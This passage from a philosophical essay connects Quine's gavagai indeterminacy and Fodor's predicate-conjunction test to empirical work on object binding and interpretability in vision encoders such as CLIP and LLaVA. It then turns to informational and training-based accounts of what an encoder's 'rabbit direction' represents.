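3. Suppose instead that both symbols apply to whole things. Then the conjunction is false whatever A stands for, because no ear is a rabbit.
4. The thinker accepts "A is a rabbit" of some things and "A is an ear" of others, but always rejects the conjunction.
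5. If the thinker is generally right about such simple matters, the two symbols do not both apply to parts.

Brook and Stainton use the front half of a rabbit in place of the ear. An eye is an undetached part of both the rabbit and its front half, so a thinker whose symbols applied to parts would sometimes accept "A is a rabbit and a front half of a rabbit", whereas one whose symbols applied to wholes never would. The test can also identify a symbol that is about parts, because someone who accepts "A is an undetached rabbit part and A is an ear" is not using the first predicate for whole rabbits.

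Fodor's test combines two nouns, so it avoids the dispute over what "white" applies to. But step 5 assumes that the thinker is reliable. Someone who used both symbols for parts but stubbornly refused to combine them would give the same answers.

### What the thinker has to be able to do

The thinker's refusal is informative only if the word joining the two halves of the sentence means "and". If it meant "is next to", the refusal would have no bearing on whether one thing can be both a rabbit and an ear. John Lee, who reviewed Fodor's book, asked what justifies assuming that a given connective is conjunction. He suspected that a translator would have to work out the connectives and the nouns together. The linguist Barbara Abbott replied in *Comments* (Abbott and Jaszczolt, 1995) with Quine's own criterion, that a connective is conjunction if people are prepared to assent to the compound when,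 and only when, they are prepared to assent to each component. A translator can apply this criterion without knowing how the nouns divide their reference.

The criterion applies to whole sentences, which causes a difficulty. A person pointing at a rabbit's ear may assent to "This is a rabbit" and also to "This is an ear". They should then assent to "This is a rabbit and this is an ear", and they might, if the first "this" refers to the animal and the second to the ear. In a similar example from Williams, someone tugs a rabbit's ear and says, "this is a white ear; but it is also a mostly black rabbit". Most listeners would take this as a pun. So the test also requires A to stand for the same thing in both halves of the conjunction.

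Quine's linguist could not simply ask about that, but Fodor had a better starting point because he believed that people think in an inner language. Whether the same inner symbol occurs twice in a formula is a fact about the formula's form, so a computer could check it. A repeated symbol need not stand for the same thing each time, as the word "this" shows. But a thinker who regularly moves from "A is F and A is G" to "A is F and G", a step philosophers call conjunction reduction, is treating A as one thing.

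Finally, the thinker has to accept some combinations and reject others. Someone who has never formed the thought "A is a rabbit and A is an ear" has not rejected it. Brook and Stainton add that someone may reject "A is a rabbit and A is in my oven" after looking in the oven, although the two predicates are compatible. Fodor would need to separate such rejections from those that come from the logical form of the thought, and Quine had given reasons to doubt that anyone can do this.

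Fodor may not need that distinction for the rabbit and the ear. If both symbols applied to parts, their conjunction would be true of the tip of any visible rabbit's ear. A thinker looking at the rabbit could see that the conjunction was true, so rejecting it would count against that reading even if the rejection was based on evidence.

### The price of the remedy

Brook and Stainton suspect that Fodor has found a difference between symbols rather than in content. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" support different inferences, but so do "rabbit" and "instance of rabbithood". Fodor has to explain why the difference in the first pair is one of content, and what attaches it to the right phrase.

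He could answer that the only inferences that matter are about whether two predicates can be true of the same thing. "Rabbit" and "instance of rabbithood" do not differ here, since neither can be true of an ear, though "undetached rabbit part" can. This seems to deal with their example.

Their other objection is harder to answer. Fodor compared the link between inner symbols and what they are about to the link between looking like a dollar bill and being one. Things that look like dollar bills nearly always are dollar bills, because the police stamp out counterfeiting. Brook and Stainton ask what plays the role of the police in thought. Something would have to make the thinker's refusals to combine predicates match the facts about which predicates can be true of the same thing, and Fodor doesn't say what. He could define incompatible predicates as those the thinker refuses to combine, but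 they call this a desperate expedient. A rule for shuffling symbols in the brain has no obvious bearing on whether an ear is a rabbit. They mention evolution as a possible answer to the related question of how thought keeps track of truth, though Fodor had little enthusiasm for evolutionary explanations.

The remedy also fits badly with the rest of Fodor's philosophy. He rejected holism, the view that the content of any thought depends on its inferential relations to all the thinker's other thoughts. According to Jacob, he held that the concept ELM has its content only because of its connection with elms, and that concepts such as TREE and ROOT contribute nothing to that content. But his remedy makes the content of RABBIT depend partly on how it combines with EAR. Fodor thought that this small amount of holism was harmless, but Brook and Stainton doubt that it can be kept small. This is a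 problem for Fodor, but someone who already thinks that content depends partly on inference can use the test without this conflict.

Gates (1996) argues more broadly in *The price of information* that none of the popular attempts to explain content in terms of causes, laws or information can solve the gavagai problem. Gates claims that each repair takes these theorists further from their goal of explaining meaning without assuming any. Fodor's remedy illustrates the difficulty, since it relies on conjunction, acceptance and sameness of reference. Quine's criterion explains conjunction in terms of assent, but assent then has to be explained too. A defender could try to explain it by describing what an accepted sentence does inside the thinker, such as guiding action and serving as a premise, without mentioning what the sentence means.

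Gates adds that leaving the problem unsolved has absurd consequences for the world outside the mind. One such consequence follows from applying the theory to the theorist's own words. If "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" have the same content because they carry the same information, then "Rabbits are undetached rabbit parts", a false claim about animals, should be as true as "Rabbits are rabbits".

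Brook and Stainton would rather drop inference and use a richer notion of cause. Rabbits and their undetached parts always occur together, but they have different causal powers. If the word "rabbit" keeps occurring in the presence of rabbits because of the powers of rabbits, then it means rabbit. But both rabbits and their parts seem to play a causal role. When someone sees a rabbit, the light that reaches the eye comes from the fur on one side, which is an undetached part, while the whole animal explains why that fur is there and why it moves as it does. Choosing the animal as the cause that matters requires a further principle, and the causal facts do not obviously provide one.

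### Readings that pass the test

Greg Ray offered three counterexamples in 1997 to show that Fodor's proposal could not succeed. Jerome Wakefield answered in 2003 that the proposal survives both Ray's objections and Gates's if it is read mainly as a test for symbols in the language of thought, not for public words. He still thought it failed, because Fodor had assumed without warrant that all the predicates in question apply to the same general kind of thing, and had relied on conjunction to remove ambiguities that it cannot reliably remove.

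A mixed reading illustrates the first fault. On this reading, RABBIT applies to undetached rabbit parts that last for years, and EAR applies to momentary stages of ears. Nothing lasts both for years and for only an instant, so "A is a rabbit and A is an ear" is never true, and the thinker is right to reject it. RABBIT therefore passes the test even though it applies to parts. Dismissing the reading as arbitrary would rely on simplicity, which had already proved a doubtful guide to what "rabbit" applies to.

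The 99 per cent reading from the debate about words causes similar trouble. If EAR applies to whole ears, the conjunction is again false, because no ear makes up 99 per cent of a rabbit. Ruling out this reading would require a predicate for something nearly as big as the rabbit, such as "everything but the whiskers", which counts as a rabbit on this reading. But many people have probably never considered whether everything but the whiskers is a rabbit, and may have no settled disposition to accept or reject the idea.

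Wilcock (2001), in *The Naturalization of Intentionality*, defends a more general escape, reinterpreting "something" along with the nouns. He argues that the right reinterpretation gives every sentence the truth value it has on the ordinary reading. For example, "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" might require that some rabbit and some ear have all their undetached parts in common. None do, so the sentence is false, as it is on the ordinary reading. But this reinterpretation treats parts only in complete sets, one for each animal, so it may reintroduce whole rabbits. Wilcock himself says that the reinterpretation still quantifies over everything the ordinary reading does.

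There is a separate reply for dot theory, on which "rabbit" applies to undetached parts that have no parts of their own. Williams suggests that a dot counts as a rabbit if it and its counterparts together make up a rabbit. He does not state the matching rule for "ear", but it would be that the dot and its counterparts make up an ear. A dot in the ear is then a rabbit but not an ear if its counterparts are all the dots in the rabbit, and an ear but not a rabbit if they are only the dots in the ear, so nothing is both under either relation.

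The conjunction can still be true if the relation changes halfway through the sentence. Dot theory needs such changes elsewhere, and Williams finds no good reason why the word "ear" should not trigger one here. Stage theory similarly makes "Something is both a statue and a lump of clay" true, but people readily accept that sentence, whereas they don't accept that something is both a rabbit and an ear. Williams therefore finds Fodor's example much more worrying for dot theory than Evans's white rabbit. To apply dot theory to thought, its defenders would also have to claim that RABBIT changes what it applies to when EAR is nearby, and they would need evidence of that from the thinker.

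### Rabbit stages again

Fodor thought that his test also ruled out rabbit stages. He reasoned that a rabbit and its ears exist at the same time, so a slice of time that includes one generally includes the other, whereas nothing can be both a rabbit and a rabbit's ear.

Mark Richard's 1997 objection that this confuses having a part with being that part seems decisive. An ear stage is part of a rabbit stage but is not itself a rabbit stage, just as a carburettor is part of a car but is not a car. "A is a rabbit and A is an ear" is therefore false on the stage reading as well, so the thinker's refusal does nothing to rule that reading out.

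A better test for stages would use two nouns that the thinker treats as incompatible even though both could apply to the same stage. Richard considers "rabbit" and "rabbit body". Someone who believes that a rabbit is one thing and its body another will reject "A is a rabbit and A is a rabbit body". On the stage reading, the sentence could be true, because the present stage of the rabbit is also the present stage of its body. To explain the rejection, the stage theorist would have to say that "rabbit" is ambiguous, sometimes applying to stages and sometimes to whole series of them. Richard replies that anyone who thinks two objects can be in the same place at the same time will need some ambiguity anyway. The test also can't rule out the stage reading for a thinker who sees nothing wrong with the sentence.

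So even if Fodor is right about parts, a thinker's refusal to call an ear a rabbit does not settle whether RABBIT is about rabbits or rabbit stages.

### A checklist for other systems

Nothing in the test requires a human brain. It could in principle apply to an animal or a network, provided that the system has the abilities Fodor took for granted in people. A system that lacks one of them may still have states with determinate content from some other source, but its combinations of predicates cannot supply that content in Fodor's way. The conditions are:

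1. The system can join two predicates in a state that is correct only if both are true of the same thing. Having RABBIT and EAR active at the same time is not enough, because both will be active whenever a rabbit's ears are in view. In a network, researchers would need to find a state or an operation that distinguishes "a rabbit and an ear" from "a rabbit that is an ear".

2. The system can keep track of A from one predicate to the other. A shared position in an image will not do. The patch at the tip of the ear belongs to the ear and also to the rabbit, so a system that assigned predicates only to positions could put RABBIT and EAR in the same place without treating any one thing as both.

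3. The system can accept some combinations and reject others. A weak activation might mean that the system rejects the combination, but it might also mean that the system has no way to represent it or has rarely met it in training. To count as a rejection, the state has to work as one in later processing, for instance by stopping the system from going on to treat the ear as a rabbit.

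## Whether vision encoders combine predicates

Fodor's test applies only to a system that can join two predicates so that both have to be true of the same thing. Engineers have studied binding in vision encoders, a closely related ability to encode which property belongs to which object in a scene. Their experiments examined how image models work and did not address Quine or Fodor, so using them to judge whether an encoder meets Fodor's conditions extends both the experiments and the argument beyond their original purposes.

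### A white rabbit and a brown dog

Suppose one photograph shows a white rabbit and a brown dog, and another shows a brown rabbit and a white dog. A toy encoder has two numbers for colour and two for the kind of animal:

- white = (1, 0) and brown = (0, 1)
- rabbit = (1, 0) and dog = (0, 1)

If the encoder adds up the colours and adds up the kinds, the first photograph gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) for colour and (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) for kind. The second photograph gives the same totals, because the order of adding makes no difference. The totals record that the scene contains something white, something brown, a rabbit and a dog, but not which animal has which colour. Later stages of the model receive the same numbers in both cases, so they cannot recover this from the totals. The code therefore cannot express "white rabbit", since it has no state that is correct when there is a white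 rabbit and incorrect when there are only a brown rabbit and a white dog.

Multiplying avoids the problem. The outer product of a colour and a kind is a matrix with a row for each colour and a column for each kind, and each entry is the product of one colour number and one kind number. For a white rabbit, the entry in the white row and the rabbit column is 1 × 1 = 1, and the other three entries are 0. Adding the matrices for the two animals in each photograph gives these entries:

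| Photograph | white × rabbit | white × dog | brown × rabbit | brown × dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White rabbit and brown dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown rabbit and white dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two matrices differ, and a later stage can find out whether there is a white rabbit by checking a single entry.

This works only because the toy encoder multiplied once for each animal. A real encoder starts with image patches. If it multiplied once for each patch and added up the results, the brown rabbit with one white foot would get a positive entry for white × rabbit, because the patch over the foot shows something that is both white and part of a rabbit. So an encoder needs to group each animal's patches and then join the animal's colour with its kind.

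### Captions with the colours swapped

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which produces one summary vector. The similarity of the two vectors measures how well a text fits an image. By 2023, researchers had noticed that CLIP often treats a caption as an unordered bag of words. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it often scored the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" higher than the correct one.

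Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, repeated this kind of test on computer-generated scenes with two objects. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the properties swapped. It chose correctly 56 per cent of the time for coloured shapes and 50 per cent for animals. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

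They then tested whether the image vector lacked the binding or whether the comparison with the text lost it. For each kind of object, such as cubes, they trained a linear probe to read that object's colour from the image vector alone, in scenes that contained another object. Choosing among eight properties, the probes were right 96 per cent of the time for shapes and 95 per cent for animals.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare these scores with the 12 per cent expected from random guessing, which makes the scores look better than they are. A probe that could detect only that a scene contained red and blue would still name the cube's colour correctly half the time. Their control experiment provides a more useful comparison. In it, they trained encoders to detect properties without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders' image vectors reached 66 per cent. The gap between 66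 and 96 per cent is good evidence that CLIP's image vectors contain binding information, at least for simple scenes. Accuracy fell to around 60 per cent as the number of objects increased.

A search task supports the same conclusion. The task is to tell whether a picture of many green spheres and red cubes also contains one red sphere. The same colours and shapes are present either way, so the answer depends on whether any single object is both red and a sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors was right more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects. When CLIP had to match the pictures to captions instead, it did no better than chance.

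The image and text encoders seem to store binding differently, and comparing their vectors directly misses it. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the text vectors by a single learned matrix without changing either encoder. This raised accuracy on the swapped captions from 58 to 95 per cent for shapes and from 50 to 94 per cent for animals. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) argues that such repairs leave binding implicit and work unreliably on new combinations. Swapped captions also remain hard for later encoders. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that SigLIP, a more recent encoder of the same type, scores 60.0 per cent when two objects change places in the caption and 71.5 per cent when two attributes do. The paper proposes extra training on separate noun phrases, such as "black sweater", and reports that this improves binding.

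LLaVA has binding problems of its own, though it does not directly inherit CLIP's matching problem, because it discards the summary vector and doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. Koishigarina and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on the search task in a 2024 study by Campbell and colleagues. Either the patch vectors lack information that the summary vector has, or they contain it and the language model did not learn to use it. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so its failures are only weak evidence about current VLMs.

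### A rule or a list

An image vector might distinguish white rabbits from brown ones without combining "white" with "rabbit". An encoder for ten colours and ten animals could have a hundred unrelated vectors, one for each combination. Such an encoder would resemble the speaker in Evans's example who needed a separate axiom for each of a hundred sentences. Fodor's test requires an encoder more like the speaker with 21 axioms, because the same symbol RABBIT must combine with different predicates.

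Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, present evidence that CLIP is closer to the list. They first show that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly a sum with one term for each object:

f(scene) ≈ u(white rabbit) + u(brown dog)

For images of animals, sums of this kind accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in CLIP's image vectors, while sums of vectors for separate concepts such as "white" and "rabbit" accounted for 71 per cent. The part that the separate concept vectors leave out matters for binding. Subtracting those vectors reduced the accuracy of a probe for single concepts from 94 per cent to 5 per cent, but reduced the accuracy of a probe for whole combinations only from 96 per cent to 85 per cent.

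Uselis and colleagues then looked for a rule that builds u(white rabbit) out of "white" and "rabbit". They trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of what the scene contained, and tested them on scenes containing only combinations missing from the training data. When the training data covered more than 30 per cent of the possible combinations, the concepts present in a scene could be identified from the predicted vectors with over 80 per cent accuracy. But for CLIP's image encoder, accuracy in identifying which concepts went together never exceeded 20 per cent. They conclude that CLIP combines concepts differently from one combination to the next.

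Failing to find a rule does not prove that none exists. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure of complexity depends on the kind of network doing the predicting, but two other prediction methods gave a similar pattern, so the choice of network is less likely to explain the result. All the scenes were synthetic.

Nothing about transformers, the type of network that CLIP uses, seems to prevent them from learning a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, most of them presented as symbols and not as pictures. With 400 possible objects, the models handled new combinations well after training on about half of them. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on new combinations rose from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage went from 30 to 40 per cent. The formula that best described these models' vectors adds up the separate concepts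 and then adds a product:

v₁(white) × v₁(rabbit) × v₂(brown) × v₂(dog)

Here × multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the subscript shows whether the concept belongs to the first or the second object. Swapping the colours replaces v₁(white) with v₁(brown) and v₂(brown) with v₂(white), so the product changes. The same formula, when fitted to CLIP, recovered the concepts but almost none of the combinations.

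If CLIP does rely on something like a list, a combination's absence from the list does not show that CLIP has ruled it out. An encoder that has entries for white rabbits and brown rabbits, but none for rabbits that are ears, cannot represent that last combination, which it would have to do to rule it out.

### Which patches belong to the same animal

The studies of CLIP's summary vector leave open how an encoder groups patches. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe that takes the vectors x and y of two patches and estimates the probability that the patches lie on the same object:

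P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b is a learned number, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Like the outer product, the formula multiplies entries of one vector by entries of the other.

Most pairs of patches in the photographs lie on different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The probe reached 82.9 per cent with CLIP, 90.2 per cent with DINOv2-Large, which was trained on images without text, and only 76.3 per cent with MAE, which was trained to fill in missing parts of images. Since these encoders have similar designs, Li and colleagues infer that grouping comes from particular kinds of training.

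The probe above seems to use more than the class of each patch, such as dog or chair, because a probe that first assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes did worse. Li and colleagues also made a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe's scores increasingly separated the individual cars, but in later layers they grouped the red cars together. With CLIP, the probe did best about two thirds of the way through the network. LLaVA takes its vectors from near the end, where some of the information about individual animals may already be lost.

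To test whether anything depends on the grouping signal, Li and colleagues shuffled it among the patches of each image. A standard score for marking out separate objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. They don't claim that this establishes a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, finds that the grouping weakens with distance. For two patches on the same object, the probability that the probe groups them follows a curve:

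P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance between the patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance, and c is the level at which it stops falling. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. CLIP showed the same pattern, with λ at about 7.6 patches, though Singal tested only one of its layers. If a rabbit fills the frame, its nose and tail may be too far apart for the encoder to group them reliably.

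Singal also compared pairs of patches on different objects. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling them apart when the objects belonged to the same class. This gap is about twice what one would expect from the similarity of the patches alone, and it remained when Singal compared only patches at similar distances. The result poses a difficulty for Evans's argument about boundaries, because these encoders are worst at separating neighbours of the same kind, like his row of white-tailed rabbits.

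Even a perfect score on the probe would not settle whether the encoder represents whole objects or their parts. Each patch shows a part of an object, and the probe estimates whether two patches show parts of the same object. This is very close to the positional counterpart relation, which holds between parts of the same rabbit in Williams's dot theory. A perfect score could therefore be explained by saying either that the encoder groups patches into whole rabbits or that it tracks which rabbit parts are counterparts. Both explanations also predict Singal's finding that the probe groups a patch on a mug's handle with a patch on the rest of the mug as readily as it groups two patches on the mug.

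### One patch, two words

Fodor distinguished pictures from sentences. *Compositionality in Visual Representations and the Hardwiring of Our Visual System* (Raftopoulos, 2025) presents his Picture Principle as the claim that every part of a picture depicts some part of whatever the whole picture depicts. A picture of a rabbit contains a picture of its ear, whereas the sentence "The rabbit is white" contains a subject and a predicate, which have different functions. Raftopoulos argues that visual representations combine as the parts of a picture do. If an encoder's vectors worked purely like a picture, they would have parts and wholes but no predicates, and Fodor's test would not apply to them.

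The vectors begin like a picture, in that the vector at the ear depends only on the ear's pixels until attention mixes in information from other patches. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) reports that this mixing makes the meaning of a single visual token more complex in deeper layers. By the last layers, the vector at the ear might encode both "ear" and "rabbit".

That would be interesting because the part reading predicts it. On that reading, RABBIT and EAR are both true of the tip of the ear.

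Researchers can look for such words with the logit lens. A language model chooses each word by multiplying its final vector by a matrix, which gives every item in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector at an image position in an earlier layer and lists the words with the highest scores. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaVA-1.5, an average of 23.7 per cent of the positions on an object yielded the correct word for it, even in the best layer for each image. In the small model Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5 per cent.

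Low figures like these may be due to the method. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared visual tokens with vectors for words within sentences, taken from about three million captions. Across 15 VLMs, this approach found at least one fitting word for 68 per cent of visual tokens, against 24 per cent for the logit lens. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that patches often yield commas or words like "a" and "in", but that the same patches yield words like "bench" and "refrigerator" once a component common to text is removed. So the vector at a position may encode "ear" even if the logit lens doesn't find it there.

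*Encoded but Unused* (2026) has the example closest to the case of the ear. In LLaVA, visual tokens for a plate in a photograph yield "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. But the example covers five tokens and shows only the top word at each layer, so the three words need not come from the same token at the same layer. All three words also apply to the plate itself, whereas the test requires one word for a part and another for the whole. *LatentLens* doesn't supply the missing evidence either, because the AI judge that decided whether each word fitted looked at a block of nine patches and accepted words for things elsewhere in the image. No study seems to have measured how often a single token yields both the name of a part and the name of the whole.

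If someone did find "ear" and "rabbit" together, "rabbit" might mean "belongs to a rabbit". This is close to the part reading, because an undetached rabbit part is a part that belongs to a rabbit, so both are true of exactly the same patches. But "belongs to a rabbit" has a component that is about whole rabbits, and the same component could occur in "next to a rabbit" or "the shadow of a rabbit". A researcher could check whether the direction that yields "rabbit" at the ear also occurs at a patch of grass beside the animal. If it does, it isn't just a label for rabbit parts. Krojer and colleagues have a category for words that describe something elsewhere in the image, which suggests that tokens sometimes carry information about things outside their own patch.

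But a defender of the part reading can also reinterpret the patch of grass, as "next to an undetached rabbit part". On a more modest description of the ear, the vector records only "ear here and rabbit here", like the looser combination of "white" and "rabbit" that Evans contrasted with "white rabbit". The vector then doesn't apply both predicates to one thing, so it neither supports the part reading nor counts against it. Finding both words would not show that the encoder applies them to the same thing.

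### Features that differ between training runs

A further problem with using a sparse autoencoder to look for states like RABBIT and EAR is that two training runs can produce different features. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on the summary vectors of CLIP and three similar models, changing only the random starting point between runs. They paired the features from different runs as closely as possible and measured their similarity, where 1 means identical. The average was about 0.16 for all features and 0.92 for the 512 that the autoencoder used most.

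Those 512 features account for 99 per cent of the total activation, so Papadimitriou and colleagues consider the core of the results stable. This is reassuring for common concepts, but a feature for rabbits' ears is probably rare and may well be among those that change.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, explain why this happens. Without further assumptions, many different sets of features can account for the same vectors equally well. Their method is an autoencoder that also favours features with equal average strength in images and texts, and they tested it on artificial data whose true features they knew. In a case where the true features had that property, it scored 0.52 for matching their activations, while a standard autoencoder scored 0.29.

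As in Quine's problem, several schemes fit all the evidence. But Quine's rival translations assign different contents to the same words, whereas two autoencoders divide the same vector into different pieces. One might have a feature for rabbits where another has features for ears and for fur. The numbers in the vector are definite, but which parts of it are the vehicles may not be. Dhimoïla and colleagues hope that better assumptions will narrow the choice. Until then, a claim that RABBIT and EAR occur together should at least hold across several training runs.

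### What a proper test would measure

A proper test would start with directions for "rabbit", "ear" and several colours that reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder. It would then check whether the encoder combines them by a rule, using versions of the two photographs of the rabbit and the dog with colours and animals that never occurred together in training. The brown rabbit with the white foot and the row of white tails would test whether the encoder combines a colour with a whole animal or only with a patch.

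Evidence that a vision encoder combines predicates would also have to show that it rejects some combinations, which none of the binding experiments were designed to test. A researcher could add the "ear" direction to every patch of a rabbit, so that the vectors represent the whole animal as an ear, and then measure "rabbit" in later layers. Adding "purple" instead would serve as a control, because a purple rabbit is possible but about as rare in photographs as a rabbit that is an ear. If adding "ear" weakened "rabbit" and adding "purple" did not, the encoder would be treating "ear" and "rabbit" as incompatible, and rarity alone could not explain the effect.

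Some of the tools for this exist. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues inserted a concept into LLaVA's answers or suppressed it by changing one autoencoder feature in CLIP's patch vectors, without changing LLaVA's language model. They set the feature to the same value at every patch, which shows that the feature affects the output but not that it can attach to one object. The proposed test would have to change only the patches of one animal. That may be difficult with CLIP, since the attempt to replace "cat" with "dog" at selected patches left the caption unchanged. The researcher would also have to measure the effect inside the encoder, because the language model may have learned from text that ears aren't rabbits.

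An encoder that passed a test of binding would have the abilities that Fodor took for granted in people, so the philosophical test could be applied to it. If it then did not combine RABBIT with EAR, that would be evidence that the two do not both apply to parts. As with people, this evidence would not rule out rabbit stages, the mixed readings or the more flexible version of dot theory, so it would not settle what the vectors are about.

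A vision encoder that failed to combine predicates might still have states with determinate content. That content would have to come from another source, such as the encoder's training or how the language model uses the encoder's vectors.

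## What training and causal history can fix

Besides the combination of predicates, philosophers have looked for the source of content in the causes of an inner state, in what evolution or learning selected the state to do, and in its relations to other states. Most were writing about animals and people, so applying their theories to a vision encoder usually means extending the theories. Suppose one direction in CLIP's patch vectors becomes active when a photograph shows a rabbit. We can call it the rabbit direction without assuming that it is about rabbits.

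### Information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes how Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) replaced a bare causal link between a state and its object with an informational one. In its probabilistic form, Dretske's condition is strict. Given the right background conditions, the rabbit direction carries the information that there is a rabbit only if

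P(there is a rabbit | the direction is active) = 1

A plastic rabbit can also activate the direction, so the probability that an activating image shows a real rabbit is less than 1. The probability is 1, however, that the image belongs to S, the set of all images that activate the direction, because the encoder always computes the same vectors from the same pixels. But if the direction represented membership in S, it could never misrepresent an image, and a state that cannot misrepresent anything is hardly a representation.

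Relaxing the condition to require only that the active direction makes a rabbit more probable would not single out rabbits as its content. The direction also makes many other things more probable, including rabbit stages, undetached rabbit parts, rabbit-shaped surfaces, certain patterns of pixels and, if people often photograph rabbits outdoors, grass. Some causes of a representation are even less relevant to its content. In the Encyclopedia's example, a blow to the head might cause someone to think of dogs, but the thought would not be about blows to the head. Similarly, a researcher can activate the rabbit direction by steering without making it represent the researcher.

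Correlation is also very common, and it isn't enough for representation. Smoke carries information about fire without representing it, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Many philosophers therefore add that, for a state to represent something, a system must use the state because of the information it carries about that thing. This requirement may rule out grass as the content, since information about grass doesn't help a language model decide whether to produce "rabbit". But it doesn't rule out the animal, its stages, its parts, its surface or the pattern, because information about any of them would help equally well.

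### What CLIP's training rewards

To say what the direction is for, we need to know how CLIP learned. The training software takes a batch of N images with their captions. If Iᵢ is the summary vector for image i and Tⱼ the one for caption j, both scaled to length 1, the score for pairing them is

sᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ · Tⱼ) / τ

The dot product is larger the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a learned number that sets how much differences between scores matter. The error for matching images to captions is

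L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

Training reduces the contrastive objective, which is the average of two terms. The first term falls as the model gives a higher probability to an image's own caption out of the N captions in the batch. The second falls as the model gives a higher probability to a caption's own image out of the N images.

Suppose the photograph of the white rabbit scores 3 with its own caption and 1 with the only other caption in the batch, "a brown dog". The probability of the right caption is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. If the other caption is instead "a brown rabbit" and scores 2.5, the probability drops to about 0.62, and making the vectors sensitive to colour would reduce the training loss more. The distinctions that the objective rewards therefore depend on which captions are in the same batch. A caption that swaps the colours of two animals would seldom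 be in the same batch as the correct one, which may be part of the reason why CLIP is poor at telling such captions apart.

Averaged over random batches, a network flexible enough to fit any pattern would do best with the following score:

s(image, caption) = log [ P(image, caption) / (P(image) × P(caption)) ] + constant

This measures how much more often an image and a caption occur together than they would by chance. Rabbits affect it only by influencing which images and captions exist.

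Now consider three conditions that the rabbit direction might track:

- There was a rabbit in front of the camera.
- The image contains a rabbit-like pattern.
- The image is of a kind that people are likely to caption "rabbit".

If all three descriptions were true of exactly the same training images, a direction that tracked one would track the others. The error depends only on the vectors, so the error and every adjustment to the encoder would be the same under all three.

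In real training data, the word "rabbit" may appear in the caption of a garden ornament ("stone rabbit") and be missing from the caption of a pet rabbit ("Sunday afternoon"). In both cases the training error depends on the caption and not on whether there was an animal, so the third condition fits the objective best. The direction may still track another condition more closely, because training seldom produces the best possible network.

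Some images would help to separate the three conditions:

| Test image | Rabbit present | Rabbit-like pattern | Likely caption includes "rabbit" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A realistic plastic rabbit | No | Yes | Yes |
| A rabbit curled up under a thin blanket | Yes | No | No |
| A Volkswagen Rabbit, a car | No | No | Yes |

Researchers could also replace "rabbit" with "hare" in every caption and retrain CLIP. A direction for rabbits or for the pattern should still develop, but images of rabbits would no longer be likely to have the caption "rabbit".

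No image can show whether the model's vectors represent a rabbit or the complete pattern of pixels in a photograph of one, because a computer-generated picture with the same pixels would produce the same vectors. Tests can only distinguish rabbits from simpler patterns, such as a patch of fur or a pair of long ears.

### Shape against texture

Robert Geirhos and colleagues ran a well-known test of this kind in 2019. In ordinary photographs, anything shaped like a cat also has a cat's fur, so a network can score well by using either shape or texture. Geirhos's group made images in which the two conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22 per cent for a standard network trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers then trained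 the same type of network on versions of the photographs with textures taken from paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object, and the network's figure rose to about 81 per cent.

The first network's "cat" states therefore depended mainly on something like fur, although the photographs and labels would have been equally consistent with a network using shape. An encoder's rabbit direction might likewise depend on white fur, and testing the encoder on a picture of a rabbit's outline filled with elephant skin would help show whether it does.

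In 2024, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues gave similar images to VLMs and found that the models often relied on shape more than their own vision encoders did. By changing only the wording of the prompt, they could move the proportion of answers based on shape from 49 to 72 per cent. In a model built like LLaVA, the prompt never reaches the encoder, so changing it cannot change the encoder's vectors. These vectors must carry information about both shape and texture, and the language model's use of that information varies with the prompt. The model's answer is therefore a poor guide to whether an encoder's vector is about shape or texture. Newer models may rely on shape more.

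Even a perfect set of tests would not solve the disjunction problem, because we can't decide which of the direction's responses are mistakes without an account of what the direction is supposed to do.

### The frog and the fly

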